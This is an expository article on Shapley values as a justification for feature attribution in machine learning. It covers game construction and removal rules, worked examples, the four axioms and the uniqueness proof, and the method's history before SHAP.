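# Shapley axioms and uniqueness as a justification for feature attribution

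## How a model's prediction becomes a cooperative game

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's inputs, called features. For example, if a bank's model scores a loan applicant, an attribution method gives her income, age and education each a number, called an attribution, that represents that feature's share of the score. This is nearly trivial for a linear model, where each feature contributes its coefficient times its value. Tree ensembles and neural networks have no such coefficients, and the effect of one feature can depend on the values of all the others.

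The best-known rule for the division is the Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for sharing the proceeds of joint work among the people who took part. Much of its appeal rests on a theorem that it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of conditions, or axioms. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on that theorem when they proposed SHAP, now a widely used attribution method and software package. But the theorem is about games, and Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that a machine-learning model is not a game by default, so someone has to turn it into one before the theorem applies.

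### Games, coalitions and the Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number to every subset of the players. Each subset S is called a coalition, and v(S) is its value. There are 2ⁿ coalitions, including the empty one and N itself. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company in which v(S) is the profit on a day when only the employees in S come to work. The problem is to decide how much of the profit earned when everyone works should go to each employee, given the profit for every possible turnout.

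A natural place to start is the marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S, which is the change in value when i joins: v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This number depends on who is already there. A waiter adds a lot to a restaurant with a cook and very little to one without. The Shapley value deals with this by taking a weighted average over all the coalitions that i could join:

φ_i(v) = Σ w(S) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

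The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. Each coalition size, from 0 to n − 1, gets a total weight of 1/n, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining either of the other players alone, and 1/3 for joining both together.

The same number has a more intuitive description. Let the players arrive one at a time in some order, and credit each with the marginal contribution to the group already present. Then average over all n! orderings:

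φ_i(v) = (1/n!) Σ_π [v(P_i(π) ∪ {i}) − v(P_i(π))]

Here π is an ordering and P_i(π) is the set of players who come before i in it. The two formulas agree because exactly |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! orderings put the members of S, and nobody else, ahead of i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! ways, and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, similarly described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. In any one ordering the players' contributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), so their averages do too.

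### Three choices that turn a prediction into a game

To apply the Shapley axioms to a model, an analyst has to define the players and assign a value to every coalition, which requires three choices.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use the term "explicand" for the input whose prediction is being explained. With all features present, the value of the game is the model's output at the explicand. For a classifier, the analyst must still choose which output to use. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared attributions for the probability, the log-odds and the final yes-or-no decision of the same model, and found that they can differ in which feature is most important and even in the sign of a feature's attribution.

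The analyst must also decide what counts as a player. In a table of data, each column is the obvious candidate. For text a player may be a word, and for an image it may be a patch of neighbouring pixels, since single pixels are too numerous and carry too little meaning. A categorical feature such as region often enters a model as several yes-or-no columns, one for each region, and *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) notes that this encoding changes the number of players. The attributions for these columns generally do not add up to what region would have received as a single player, and *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls the belief that they do a common misconception. *groupShapley* (2021) avoids the problem by treating the whole group of columns as one player from the start.

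Changing how a feature is recorded can change its attribution even when the number of players stays the same. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) took one person from a census income dataset and replaced exact age with twelve age bands, without changing the classifier or the SHAP software. Age fell from the most important feature to the fifth.

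The remaining choice is the removal rule, which fixes what the model outputs when some features are absent. It is the least obvious of the three choices, because most models cannot run on part of an input. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that simulate removal. Some train a separate model for every subset of features, but the resulting attributions then describe all of those models, most of which nobody uses. The usual approach keeps one model and substitutes values for the absent features. Below, x is the explicand, x_S contains its values for the present features, and R is the set of absent features. Three rules for choosing the substitute values are the most common.

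Baseline removal replaces absent features with fixed reference values b:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_R)

Marginal removal averages the model's output over draws of the absent features from the data, and these draws ignore the values of the present features:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Conditional removal also averages over draws, but only over those that fit the present features:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

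Baseline removal needs only one run of the model per coalition, but someone has to choose the baseline, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that tabular data rarely contain a neutral reference point. Zero is a common choice but can be a poor one. Chen and colleagues give a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, and explain one man's prediction twice, coding male as 0 and then as 1. The two versions of the model are equivalent, but against a baseline of zeros, gender gets an attribution of 0 under the first coding and −10 under the second.

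Marginal removal avoids relying on a single arbitrary baseline by averaging the results over many baselines, typically rows of the training data. However, it can produce impossible inputs, such as a tall adult with an infant's weight. Conditional removal keeps the combinations realistic but is hard to compute. If the explicand is 5.879 feet tall, the dataset may contain nobody else of exactly that height, so the analyst has to use another model to estimate the distribution of the removed features at that height.

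The choice of removal method sometimes makes no difference. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) proves that marginal and conditional removal give the same game when the features are statistically independent, and that for a linear model, marginal removal gives the same game as a baseline at the features' averages. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditional removal, then approximated them by marginal removal, assuming independence, and by a baseline of averages, assuming linearity as well. Real features are seldom independent, so two sets of "SHAP values" for one prediction may come from different games.

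### A worked example

Take a model with three features:

f = 2·x1 + 4·x1·x2 + 6·x1·x2·x3

Let the explicand be (1, 1, 1) and the baseline for baseline removal be (0, 0, 0), with each feature as a player. The value of a coalition is the model's output when its members are set to 1 and the other features are set to 0.

| Features present | Input to the model | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
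| x1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| x2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| x3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| x1, x2 | (1, 1, 0) | 6 |
| x1, x3 | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| x2, x3 | (0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| x1, x2, x3 | (1, 1, 1) | 12 |

The prediction is 12, the value with no features present is 0, and so there are 12 units to divide. The subset formula gives:

- x1: (1/3)·2 + (1/6)·6 + (1/6)·2 + (1/3)·12 = 6
- x2: (1/3)·0 + (1/6)·4 + (1/6)·0 + (1/3)·10 = 4
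- x3: (1/3)·0 + (1/6)·0 + (1/6)·0 + (1/3)·6 = 2

In the line for x2, for instance, the 4 is the step from 2 to 6 when x2 joins x1, and the 10 is the step from 2 to 12 when x2 joins x1 and x3. Averaging over the six orderings leads to the same place:

| Order of arrival | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
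| x3, x1, x2 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The model's formula provides a quick check. The term worth 2 depends only on x1, the term worth 4 depends on x1 and x2 together, and the term worth 6 depends on all three. These amounts are the game's Harsanyi dividends, the parts of its value that belong to a set of features jointly and to none of its smaller subsets. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) explains that the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the features in its set. So x1 gets 2 + 2 + 2, x2 gets 2 + 2, and x3 gets 2.

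Each of the three choices affects the attributions in this example. With the explicand (1, 1, 0), the model outputs 6, and the attributions are 4, 2 and 0. With the explicand (1, 1, 1) but x2 and x3 merged into one player, there are only two orderings. Feature x1 contributes 2 when it comes first and 12 when it comes second, which averages to 7, and the merged player gets the other 5. As separate players, x2 and x3 received a total of 6.

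The removal rule can have a larger effect. Suppose all three features are always equal in the data, with half the rows at (0, 0, 0) and half at (1, 1, 1). With no features present, both marginal and conditional removal give the average prediction of 6, which leaves 6 units to divide. Marginal removal fills in the missing features with zeros half the time and ones the other half, which halves every marginal contribution in the table. Under conditional removal, any one present feature determines the other two, so every coalition except the empty one is worth 12, and the first feature added receives all 6 units.

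| Removal rule | Value with no features | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Marginal | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Conditional | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three rows are correct Shapley values for the same model at the same explicand.

### What the axiomatic argument claims

Instead of averaging over orderings, an analyst could fix the order x1, x2, x3 and report 2, 4 and 6, which also add up to 12. The case for averaging rests on a few conditions, usually efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity, and a proof that only the Shapley value satisfies them all for every game. Sobolev's *Shapley value*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives a compact statement with the dummy condition folded into efficiency. An analyst who accepts the conditions doesn't have to defend the factorials in the formula separately. Anyone who prefers another rule has to give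 up at least one condition, and fixing the order gives up symmetry.

The uniqueness argument is strong if its premises hold, but Shapley's conditions may not suit feature attribution. He wrote them for games whose players receive a payoff, and features receive nothing. Il Idrissi and colleagues think explanation needs only efficiency, which ties the attributions to the prediction, and many rules besides Shapley's satisfy that condition.

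Some machine-learning papers state the theorem with different conditions, so a new proof is needed to show that it still holds. Lundberg and Lee, for example, replaced the classical conditions with local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and claimed that only one attribution method satisfies all three for a given way of simplifying the input.

A last doubt is whether the theorem describes the model or only the game. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, use a toy model that recommends job applicants to a moving company and uses only whether the applicant is male. In their made-up data, every good lifter is a man. For a man who lifts well, marginal removal gives 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting, while conditional removal gives 0.05 to each, although the model never uses lifting. Both results satisfy every axiom, each for its own game. The theorem does settle how to divide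 credit once the game is fixed, so Sundararajan and Najmi seem to go too far when they conclude that such differences make the uniqueness result meaningless. But it doesn't determine which game to use, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, judge that this is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

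## The four Shapley axioms and the proof that they fix one rule

A rule φ takes any game v on a fixed set N of n features and returns a number φ_i(v) for each feature i. According to Shapley's theorem, exactly one rule satisfies four axioms on all such games. The usual statement assumes that the empty coalition is worth 0. If a model's output with no features present is 6, as it was under marginal removal in the worked example, the analyst first subtracts 6 from every coalition's value, which leaves the marginal contributions unchanged.

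### The axioms

The four conditions apply to all games v and w and all features i and j:

- Efficiency: Σ_i φ_i(v) = v(N).
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φ_i(v) = φ_j(v).
- Dummy: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S, then φ_i(v) = 0.
- Additivity: φ_i(v + w) = φ_i(v) + φ_i(w), where v + w is the game that gives each coalition the sum of its values in v and w.

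The name "efficiency" comes from economics, and Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, points out that the name is loose. It suits games in which separate groups never earn more apart than they would together. Casajus (2012), in *Topics in Cooperative Game Theory*, gives a game it doesn't suit, in which two players earn 2 each alone but only 3 as a pair, so they would do better to split up. Features can't split up, and in attribution the axiom only requires the attributions to add up to the prediction minus the value with no features present.

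Shapley's 1953 paper, *A Value for n-Person Games*, uses a different list of axioms. Under its symmetry axiom, renumbering the players must renumber their shares in the same way and change nothing else. The version above follows from this axiom, because swapping the numbers of two symmetric players leaves the game unchanged, so their shares must be equal. The converse is false, as Casajus notes, so a proof that uses only the version above assumes less.

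Shapley also used a single carrier axiom where modern lists have efficiency and dummy. Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, defines a carrier as a coalition D for which v(S) = v(S ∩ D) for every S, so players outside D never change a coalition's value. The carrier axiom requires the members of any carrier to share exactly v(N) among themselves. The full set N is always a carrier, which gives efficiency. If player i is a dummy, the set of everyone except i is also a carrier and must share all of v(N), so i gets nothing. Conversely, efficiency and dummy together imply the carrier axiom, since all players outside a carrier are dummies. Sobolev calls the carrier axiom "efficiency".

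Additivity is the hardest of the four to motivate. Narahari's example is a cricket match in which a team faces one game if it wins the toss and another if it loses. A player's expected share before the toss should equal the average of the two possible shares after it. For a model, the natural case is a sum of smaller models, such as a forest whose prediction is the sum of its trees' outputs. Additivity lets an analyst explain each tree separately, with the same removal rule, and add up the results. Serrano gives the axiom less normative weight than the others and regards it as a mathematical property that keeps the computation simple. *The Shapley value*, a set of lecture notes from Paris Dauphine University, raises the objection that people may behave differently in a combined game than in either part. This seems to have little force for features, because they don't choose how to act.

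Many machine-learning papers assume linearity, which is additivity plus the condition that φ_i(c·v) = c·φ_i(v) for any number c. The theorem doesn't need this extra condition. Casajus shows that additivity already implies it when c is a fraction. For example, 3v is v + v + v, so its attributions are three times those of v, and by the same reasoning, dividing v by 3 divides its attributions by 3. For other values of c, the proof below derives the attributions from the remaining axioms.

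### The Shapley value satisfies all four

A proof of the theorem has to show that at least one rule satisfies the axioms and that no other rule does. The first part requires checking that the Shapley value's ordering formula satisfies each axiom.

Efficiency holds because the contributions in any one ordering add up to v(N). A dummy contributes 0 in every ordering, so its average is 0. Additivity holds because a feature's marginal contribution in v + w is the sum of its marginal contributions in v and in w.

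To prove symmetry, suppose i and j are symmetric, and pair each ordering in which i comes before j with the ordering that swaps the two. In the first ordering, i joins a coalition that contains neither of them. In the second, j joins the same coalition and adds the same value. The later arrivals, j in the first ordering and i in the second, also add equal value, because they join coalitions of equal value and form the same coalition. So i and j receive equal totals over each pair of orderings.

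### Why no other rule does

The second half of the proof breaks a game into simple pieces. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) adapts the short proof in Dubey's *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1975) to feature attribution.

The pieces are unanimity games. For a nonempty set of features T, the unanimity game u_T is worth 1 to every coalition that contains all of T, and 0 to every other coalition. Under baseline removal, the worked example already has this form, because each product in its model counts only when all of its features are present:

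v = 2·u_{1} + 4·u_{1,2} + 6·u_{1,2,3}

Every game has a decomposition like this, v = Σ λ_T·u_T, with one weight λ_T for each nonempty set T. The weights are the Harsanyi dividends. To find them, start with the single features and work up to larger sets:

λ_T = v(T) − (the sum of λ_R over all smaller nonempty sets R inside T)

A single feature's dividend is its value alone. A pair's dividend is the pair's value minus the two single dividends, and so on. Each step has exactly one answer, so a game has exactly one decomposition. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) states the result of the recursion as a single formula:

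λ_T = Σ_{S⊆T} (−1)^{|T|−|S|}·v(S)

In the worked example, the recursion gives the dividend of all three features as 12 − 2 − 4 = 6. The single formula also gives 12 − 6 − 2 − 0 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 6.

Now let φ be any rule that satisfies the four axioms, and apply it to one piece c·u_T, where c can be any number.

1. A feature outside T never changes a coalition's value, so dummy gives it 0.
2. Any two features in T are symmetric, since a coalition that lacks either one is worth 0. Symmetry gives all the members of T the same amount.
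3. Efficiency makes the amounts add up to c, so each member of T gets c/|T|.

Additivity then puts the pieces back together:

φ_i(v) = Σ λ_T/|T|, summed over the sets T that contain i

The right-hand side depends only on the game. Any two rules that satisfy the axioms must therefore give the same number to every feature in every game. For the worked example, the steps produce this table:

| Piece | x1 | x2 | x3 |
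|---|---|---|---|
| 2·u_{1} | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4·u_{1,2} | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6·u_{1,2,3} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Since the ordering formula satisfies the axioms, it has to agree with the dividend formula. We can also see why directly. When features arrive in random order, the 6 units of the last piece appear when the last of its three features arrives. Each of the three is equally likely to be last, so each is credited with 6/3 on average. Serrano finds it surprising that the theorem produces averages of marginal contributions, because the axioms other than dummy give little hint of them.

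Dividends can be negative. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) gives a three-player game in which player 2 is worth 2 alone and the other two are worth 0. The pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} are worth 5, 6 and 7, and all three players together are worth 10. The dividends are 2 for player 2, then 3, 6 and 5 for the pairs. These add up to 16, so the dividend of the full set is 10 − 16 = −6. In the proof, this dividend is split equally like any other, so each player receives −2. Player 1 gets 3/2 + 6/2 − 2 = 2.5, player 2 gets 4 and player 3 gets 3.5.

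The Dauphine notes state the dummy axiom more broadly, requiring that a player who adds the same amount to every coalition get exactly that amount. This follows from the dividend formula, so it doesn't need a separate axiom. Such a player belongs to no coalition with a nonzero dividend except the one containing it alone, so the formula gives it the value it has alone. Adding a term 3·x4 to the example model, for instance, would give x4 an attribution of 3 and leave the others unchanged.

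The argument also applies to models with several outputs, such as a classifier that scores three diagnoses. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that the four axioms, restated for games whose values are lists of numbers, allow only one rule, which is to compute ordinary Shapley values for each output separately. The scores for one diagnosis therefore cannot affect the attributions for another. In a unanimity game that is nonzero only in the first output, the members must share the first output's value equally, and efficiency and symmetry give them 0 in every other output. Additivity extends this to all games.

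### Dropping one axiom at a time

None of the four axioms follows from the other three, so none is redundant. To see this, we can add a fourth feature, x4, that the example model ignores. The prediction is still 12, and x4 is a dummy.

| Rule | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Total | Axiom it violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 | none |
| Equal split | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | dummy |
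| Equal split among non-dummy features | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 12 | additivity |
| Fixed ordering x1, x2, x3, x4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 12 | symmetry |
| Banzhaf value | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 10.5 | efficiency |

Equal split gives each feature v(N) divided by the number of features, regardless of the game's other values. It gives symmetric features equal credit and is additive across games, but it assigns x4 a quarter of the credit for a prediction that x4 does not affect.

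Excluding the dummies fixes that fault but breaks additivity. The revised rule gives 2 to x1 in the first piece, 2 each to x1 and x2 in the second, and 2 each to x1, x2 and x3 in the third. These add up to 6 for x1, 4 for x2 and 2 for x3, but the rule gives each feature 4 when it is applied to the whole game at once.

*Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* describes a less obvious rule that also lacks additivity, the proportional Shapley value, which splits each dividend in proportion to what the players are worth alone. In the example, only x1 is worth anything alone, so it gets all 12 units. Now suppose we add a term 2·x2 to the model. Then x1 and x2 are each worth 2 alone, so they split the shared dividends equally and each get 7. The attribution of x1 falls from 12 to 7, although the new term does not involve x1. Additivity prevents this because the new term is a separate game in which x1 is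 a dummy.

The fixed ordering gives all of each piece to the feature in it that arrives last. In the piece 6·u_{1,2,3}, the three features are interchangeable, yet x3 gets all 6 units. Casajus makes the same point with a less extreme rule, the weighted Shapley value, which gives every player a fixed positive weight and splits each dividend in proportion to the weights. If x3 has weight 4 and the others have weight 1, the attributions are 5, 3, 4 and 0. An analyst might choose such weights, but the reason for them has to come from outside the game.

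The Banzhaf value averages a feature's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition it could join. x2 and x3 are both present in a quarter of the coalitions x1 could join, so x1 gets 6/4 = 1.5 from the last piece. By the same reasoning, x2 and x3 also get 1.5 each, so the three features together receive 4.5 of the piece's 6 units, which explains the missing 1.5 in the total. The Banzhaf value belongs to the semivalues, a family that Neyman, Dubey and Weber (1981), in *Value Theory without Efficiency*, characterized by dropping efficiency and keeping Shapley's other axioms.

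### The axioms compare answers across games

Two of the four violations in the table are visible in the numbers. Equal split gives 3 to x4, a dummy, and the Banzhaf total falls short of 12. The other two aren't visible, because the attributions 4, 4, 4, 0 and 2, 4, 6, 0 both add up to 12 and give x4 nothing. They can't violate symmetry in this game, because no two of its features are symmetric. Additivity relates the attributions for different games, so it doesn't constrain a single game.

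Applied to this game alone, the axioms allow any attributions that give x4 zero and add up to 12, including 12, 0, 0, 0 and −5, 17, 0, 0. The theorem excludes everything except 6, 4, 2, 0 only because of what the same rule would have to give in other games, such as 6·u_{1,2,3}, which is the game of a different model. Someone who defends 6, 4, 2, 0 by appeal to the axioms is therefore defending a rule for dividing credit in many games, most of which nobody has asked about. This is a bigger commitment than it may seem when the axioms are presented as properties of one explanation.

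The standard statement of the uniqueness theorem covers every game on N, but Neyman (1989) proved in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that far fewer games are enough. For any game v, the axioms need only apply to the additive group generated by the subgames of v. A subgame keeps the features in some coalition S and treats all the others as permanently absent. The additive group contains every game formed by adding and subtracting these subgames.

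The worked example shows why this is enough. The subgame with only x1 is 2·u_{1}. The subgame with x1 and x2 is 2·u_{1} + 4·u_{1,2}, and subtracting the first from the second leaves 4·u_{1,2}. Subtracting the second from the full game leaves 6·u_{1,2,3}. All three pieces are in the group, so the proof needs no other games. The same method works in general because the formula for dividends adds and subtracts subgames in this way.

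Neyman's result is an improvement for feature attribution because the comparison games are closely related to the model being explained. Under baseline removal, a subgame is the game of the same model with some inputs frozen at their baseline values. The analyst must still accept that attributions should add up across these games. Neyman's result also holds with a condition called strong positivity in place of additivity. This is similar in spirit to Young's 1985 theorem, which replaces additivity and dummy with a condition on marginal contributions.

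Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, describes another way to avoid large classes of games, which he and Andreu Mas-Colell had developed. It assigns a single number P(S), called the potential, to each coalition S, with P(∅) = 0. A player's share in the game restricted to S is the drop in potential when that player leaves, P(S) − P(S \ {i}). The only requirement is that these shares add up to v(S) for every S. In the worked example with three features, this gives the following potentials:

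| Coalition | Potential |
|---|---|
| x1 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 |
| x1, x2 | 4 |
| x1, x3 | 2 |
| x2, x3 | 0 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 6 |

For the pair x1 and x2, for instance, the two shares are P − 0 and P − 2, and they must add up to 6, so P is 4. In the full game, x1 gets 6 − 0 = 6, x2 gets 6 − 2 = 4 and x3 gets 6 − 4 = 2. This derivation does not use symmetry, dummy or additivity as assumptions. But it is harder to justify defining credit as drops in a potential than to justify giving interchangeable features equal credit.

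### When the class of games is smaller

Uniqueness can be harder to prove for a smaller class of games, and is sometimes false, because additivity applies only when the sum of two games is also in the class. Shapley's original theorem covered superadditive games, in which two separate groups earn at least as much together as apart. A piece with a negative dividend, such as −6·u_{1,2,3}, is not superadditive, so the proof above doesn't apply directly. Moving the negative pieces to the other side of the equation fixes this. In the three-player game with dividends 2, 3, 6, 5 and −6, adding 6·u_{1,2,3} to the game gives the sum of the four positive pieces. Every game in that equation is superadditive, so additivity applies and gives the same answer as before.

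Dubey examined simple games, in which every coalition is worth either 0 or 1. These arise in attribution when the model's output is a yes-or-no decision and its output at the baseline is no. He found that the axioms still single out the Shapley value on the class of all simple games, but not on the class of monotonic simple games, where adding a player to a coalition never lowers its worth from 1 to 0.

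The four axioms do not fix one rule on monotonic simple games because additivity rarely applies there. In every such game except the one worth 0 everywhere, the full set N is worth 1. Adding two of these games makes N worth 2, so the sum is not a simple game. Additivity therefore applies only when one of the two games is worth 0 everywhere, and equal split among the non-dummy features satisfies all four axioms, as the Shapley value does. Without the monotonicity requirement, the class includes games that are worth 1 for exactly one coalition. Any simple game can be built by adding these one at a time without any coalition's value exceeding 1, so additivity applies to enough games for the axioms to fix one rule.

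Dubey restored the Shapley value's uniqueness on the monotonic class by replacing additivity with what is now known as the transfer axiom. This axiom concerns two games, v and w, and two combinations of them that also take only the values 0 and 1. One combination is worth 1 when v or w is, and the other is worth 1 only when both are. Each player's shares in the two combinations must add up to the same total as the player's shares in v and w.

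## Shapley values in model explanation before SHAP

Decades before SHAP, statisticians divided credit among a model's inputs by averaging each input's contribution over orderings of the inputs. They first used this method to measure how much each input matters to a model as a whole, and they did not appeal to Shapley's axioms. Researchers began using Shapley values to explain single predictions around 2010.

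### Variance shares in regression

Linear regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of predictors, and its R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions account for. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, notes that people who commission regression analyses often want a separate share of R² for each predictor. This is easy when the predictors are uncorrelated, because each one adds the same amount to R² whichever others are in the model. Correlated predictors carry overlapping information, so the amount each one adds depends on the order in which they enter the model.

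In a 1980 textbook, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed averaging, over all orders of entry, the increase in R² when a predictor is added to a regression. This average is the predictor's Shapley value in a game where the players are the predictors and v(S) is the R² of a regression refitted with only the predictors in S.

For example, suppose an outcome equals 2·X1 + X2 plus random noise. Both predictors have variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and the noise has variance 3. The predictors explain a variance of 4 + 1 + 2 = 7, where the 2 comes from their correlation. The total variance is 10, so R² is 0.7. A regression on X1 alone has an R² of 0.625, because X1 also predicts part of the omitted X2, and a regression on X2 alone has an R² of 0.4.

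| Order of entry | X1 | X2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | 0.625 | 0.075 | 0.7 |
| X2, X1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.4625 | 0.2375 | 0.7 |

These shares follow from Grömping's formula for two predictors. In units of variance, X1's share is its own 4, plus half of the 2 that comes from the correlation, minus 0.375 that goes to the weaker predictor, which makes 4.625 out of 10. The averaging therefore brings the shares of correlated predictors closer together.

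William Kruskal popularized the idea in 1987, but he mainly recommended a variant that measures each increase as a fraction of the variance still unexplained. In the example, X2 explains 0.075 of the remaining 0.375 when it enters second, so its increase counts as 0.2. The averages are 0.5625 for X1 and 0.3 for X2. They add up to more than R², so this variant violates efficiency.

Grömping describes the original justification of the 1980 proposal as quite ad hoc. Researchers in several fields reinvented the method under names such as hierarchical partitioning and dominance analysis. Stufken pointed out in 1992 that hierarchical partitioning gives the Shapley value, and Lipovetsky and Conklin derived the same shares from game theory in 2001.

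### Feldman's objection

Suppose the true coefficient of X2 in the example is 0, and the noise has variance 6, so that the total variance is still 10. A regression on X1 alone now has an R² of 0.4, and adding X2 does not raise it. But a regression on X2 alone still has an R² of 0.1, because X2 is correlated with X1. The averages are 0.35 for X1 and 0.05 for X2.

The economist Barry Feldman considers this second share undeserved. He writes in *A Theory of Attribution* (2007) that a factor can appear important merely because it is correlated with factors in the true model. The dummy axiom doesn't remove this share, because X2 raises R² from 0 to 0.1 when it enters first and so isn't a dummy. Feldman therefore proposed an exclusion axiom, which gives no share to a predictor that adds nothing when it enters last, provided that all the others do add something.

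His rule still averages over orderings, but with unequal weights. After each step in an ordering, the predictors yet to enter have some R² left to add. The ordering's weight is proportional to the reciprocal of the product of these amounts, so an ordering counts for more if its early predictors leave little for the later ones to explain.

With two predictors, the weight on "X1 first" is the amount X1 adds when it enters last, divided by the sum of that amount and the amount X2 adds when it enters last. In the original example this is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.075) = 0.8, and the shares become 0.56 and 0.14. When X2 has a zero coefficient, the weight is 0.3/(0.3 + 0) = 1, so X2 always enters last and its share is zero.

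Feldman also gave an axiomatic argument for this choice of weights. He looked for probability distributions over orderings that meet three conditions. Roughly, the weights may depend only on the contributions of sets of factors, they must have a simple sum or product form, and adding a factor that has no joint effects with the others must not change the others' relative order. Only two rules qualify, the Shapley value and his own proportional value. Adding the exclusion axiom selects the proportional value, while adding an inclusion axiom, which requires every factor that contributes in some ordering to contribute in one with positive weight, selects the Shapley value. Satisfying exclusion means giving up additivity, because the weights on the orderings then depend on the game.

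Grömping doubts that exclusion is always desirable. Suppose X1 affects the outcome only through X2 and X3. Its coefficient is 0 once X2 and X3 are in the regression, yet someone could still change the outcome by changing X1. Suppose instead that X2 affects X1, X3 and the outcome, while X1 affects nothing. X1 again has a coefficient of 0, but this time a zero share seems right. The same regression fits both cases, so R² alone can't determine which share is correct.

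She also simulated both rules with four predictors, repeating each setting 500 times. Feldman's shares varied clearly more from sample to sample when the predictors were positively correlated. She prefers equal weights when the question is causal, and Feldman's rule when exclusion is essential. This seems sensible, but it means that the choice of axioms has to depend on the purpose of the analysis.

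### Lesions, feature selection and Shapley effects

Two early uses in machine learning adopted the Shapley value along with its axioms. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) cite both as precedents in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. Keinan and colleagues used the Shapley value in 2004 to locate functions in biological and artificial neural networks. The players are parts of the network, such as neurons, and v(S) is how well the network performs after the experimenter damages every part outside S, without retraining the network.

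Cohen, Dror and Ruppin adapted this framework to feature selection in 2007. The players are candidate features, and v(S) is the accuracy of a classifier trained on S alone, so each coalition needs a new classifier. The efficiency axiom matters less here because the aim is to decide which features to keep, not to account for a total.

Shapley effects, which the statistician Art Owen introduced in 2014, return to variance but keep the model fixed. The players are the model's inputs, and v(S) is the variance of the model's average output given the inputs in S:

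v(S) = Var(E[f(X) | X_S])

Owen started from the four classical axioms and divided the output's total variance among the inputs. Suppose a model multiplies two independent inputs that are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. Neither input explains any variance alone, but together they explain all of it, so each gets half. For a linear model with normally distributed inputs, v(S) is the variance that a regression on S would explain, so the shares are proportional to those of Lindeman, Merenda and Gold.

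*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren and Hahn, 2022) places Owen's work in sensitivity analysis, which often deals with slow simulations of physical systems that have few inputs. Feldman's objection applies there too, since an input the model ignores can explain variance through its correlation with another. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) therefore develops a proportional alternative for dependent inputs.

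### From whole models to single predictions

None of these methods can explain why a model rejected a particular loan application. Variance shares describe a population and are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered one person's score.

General methods for explaining single predictions existed by 2008, but they removed one feature at a time. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show the weakness of this approach with the expression "1 OR 1", whose result is 1. Hiding either value leaves the result certain, so such a method gives neither value any importance.

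In 2009, Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja proposed explaining a prediction by examining every subset of features. In the corresponding game, the players are the feature values of the instance being explained, and v(S) is the prediction of a classifier retrained on only the features in S, minus the prediction with no features. Examining every subset accounts for redundancy between features, but the number of classifiers to train doubles with each added feature.

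The 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko keeps a single classifier. It uses a version of marginal removal that gives equal weight to every combination of values for the absent features, however rare the combination is in the data. In the game, the value of a set of features is the average prediction when those features are known minus the average prediction when none are.

The authors split the prediction into its Harsanyi dividends, which they call interactions, and divided each one equally among the features involved, reasoning that it would not exist if any one of them were missing. They had not started from Shapley's formula, but they proved that the result is the Shapley value.

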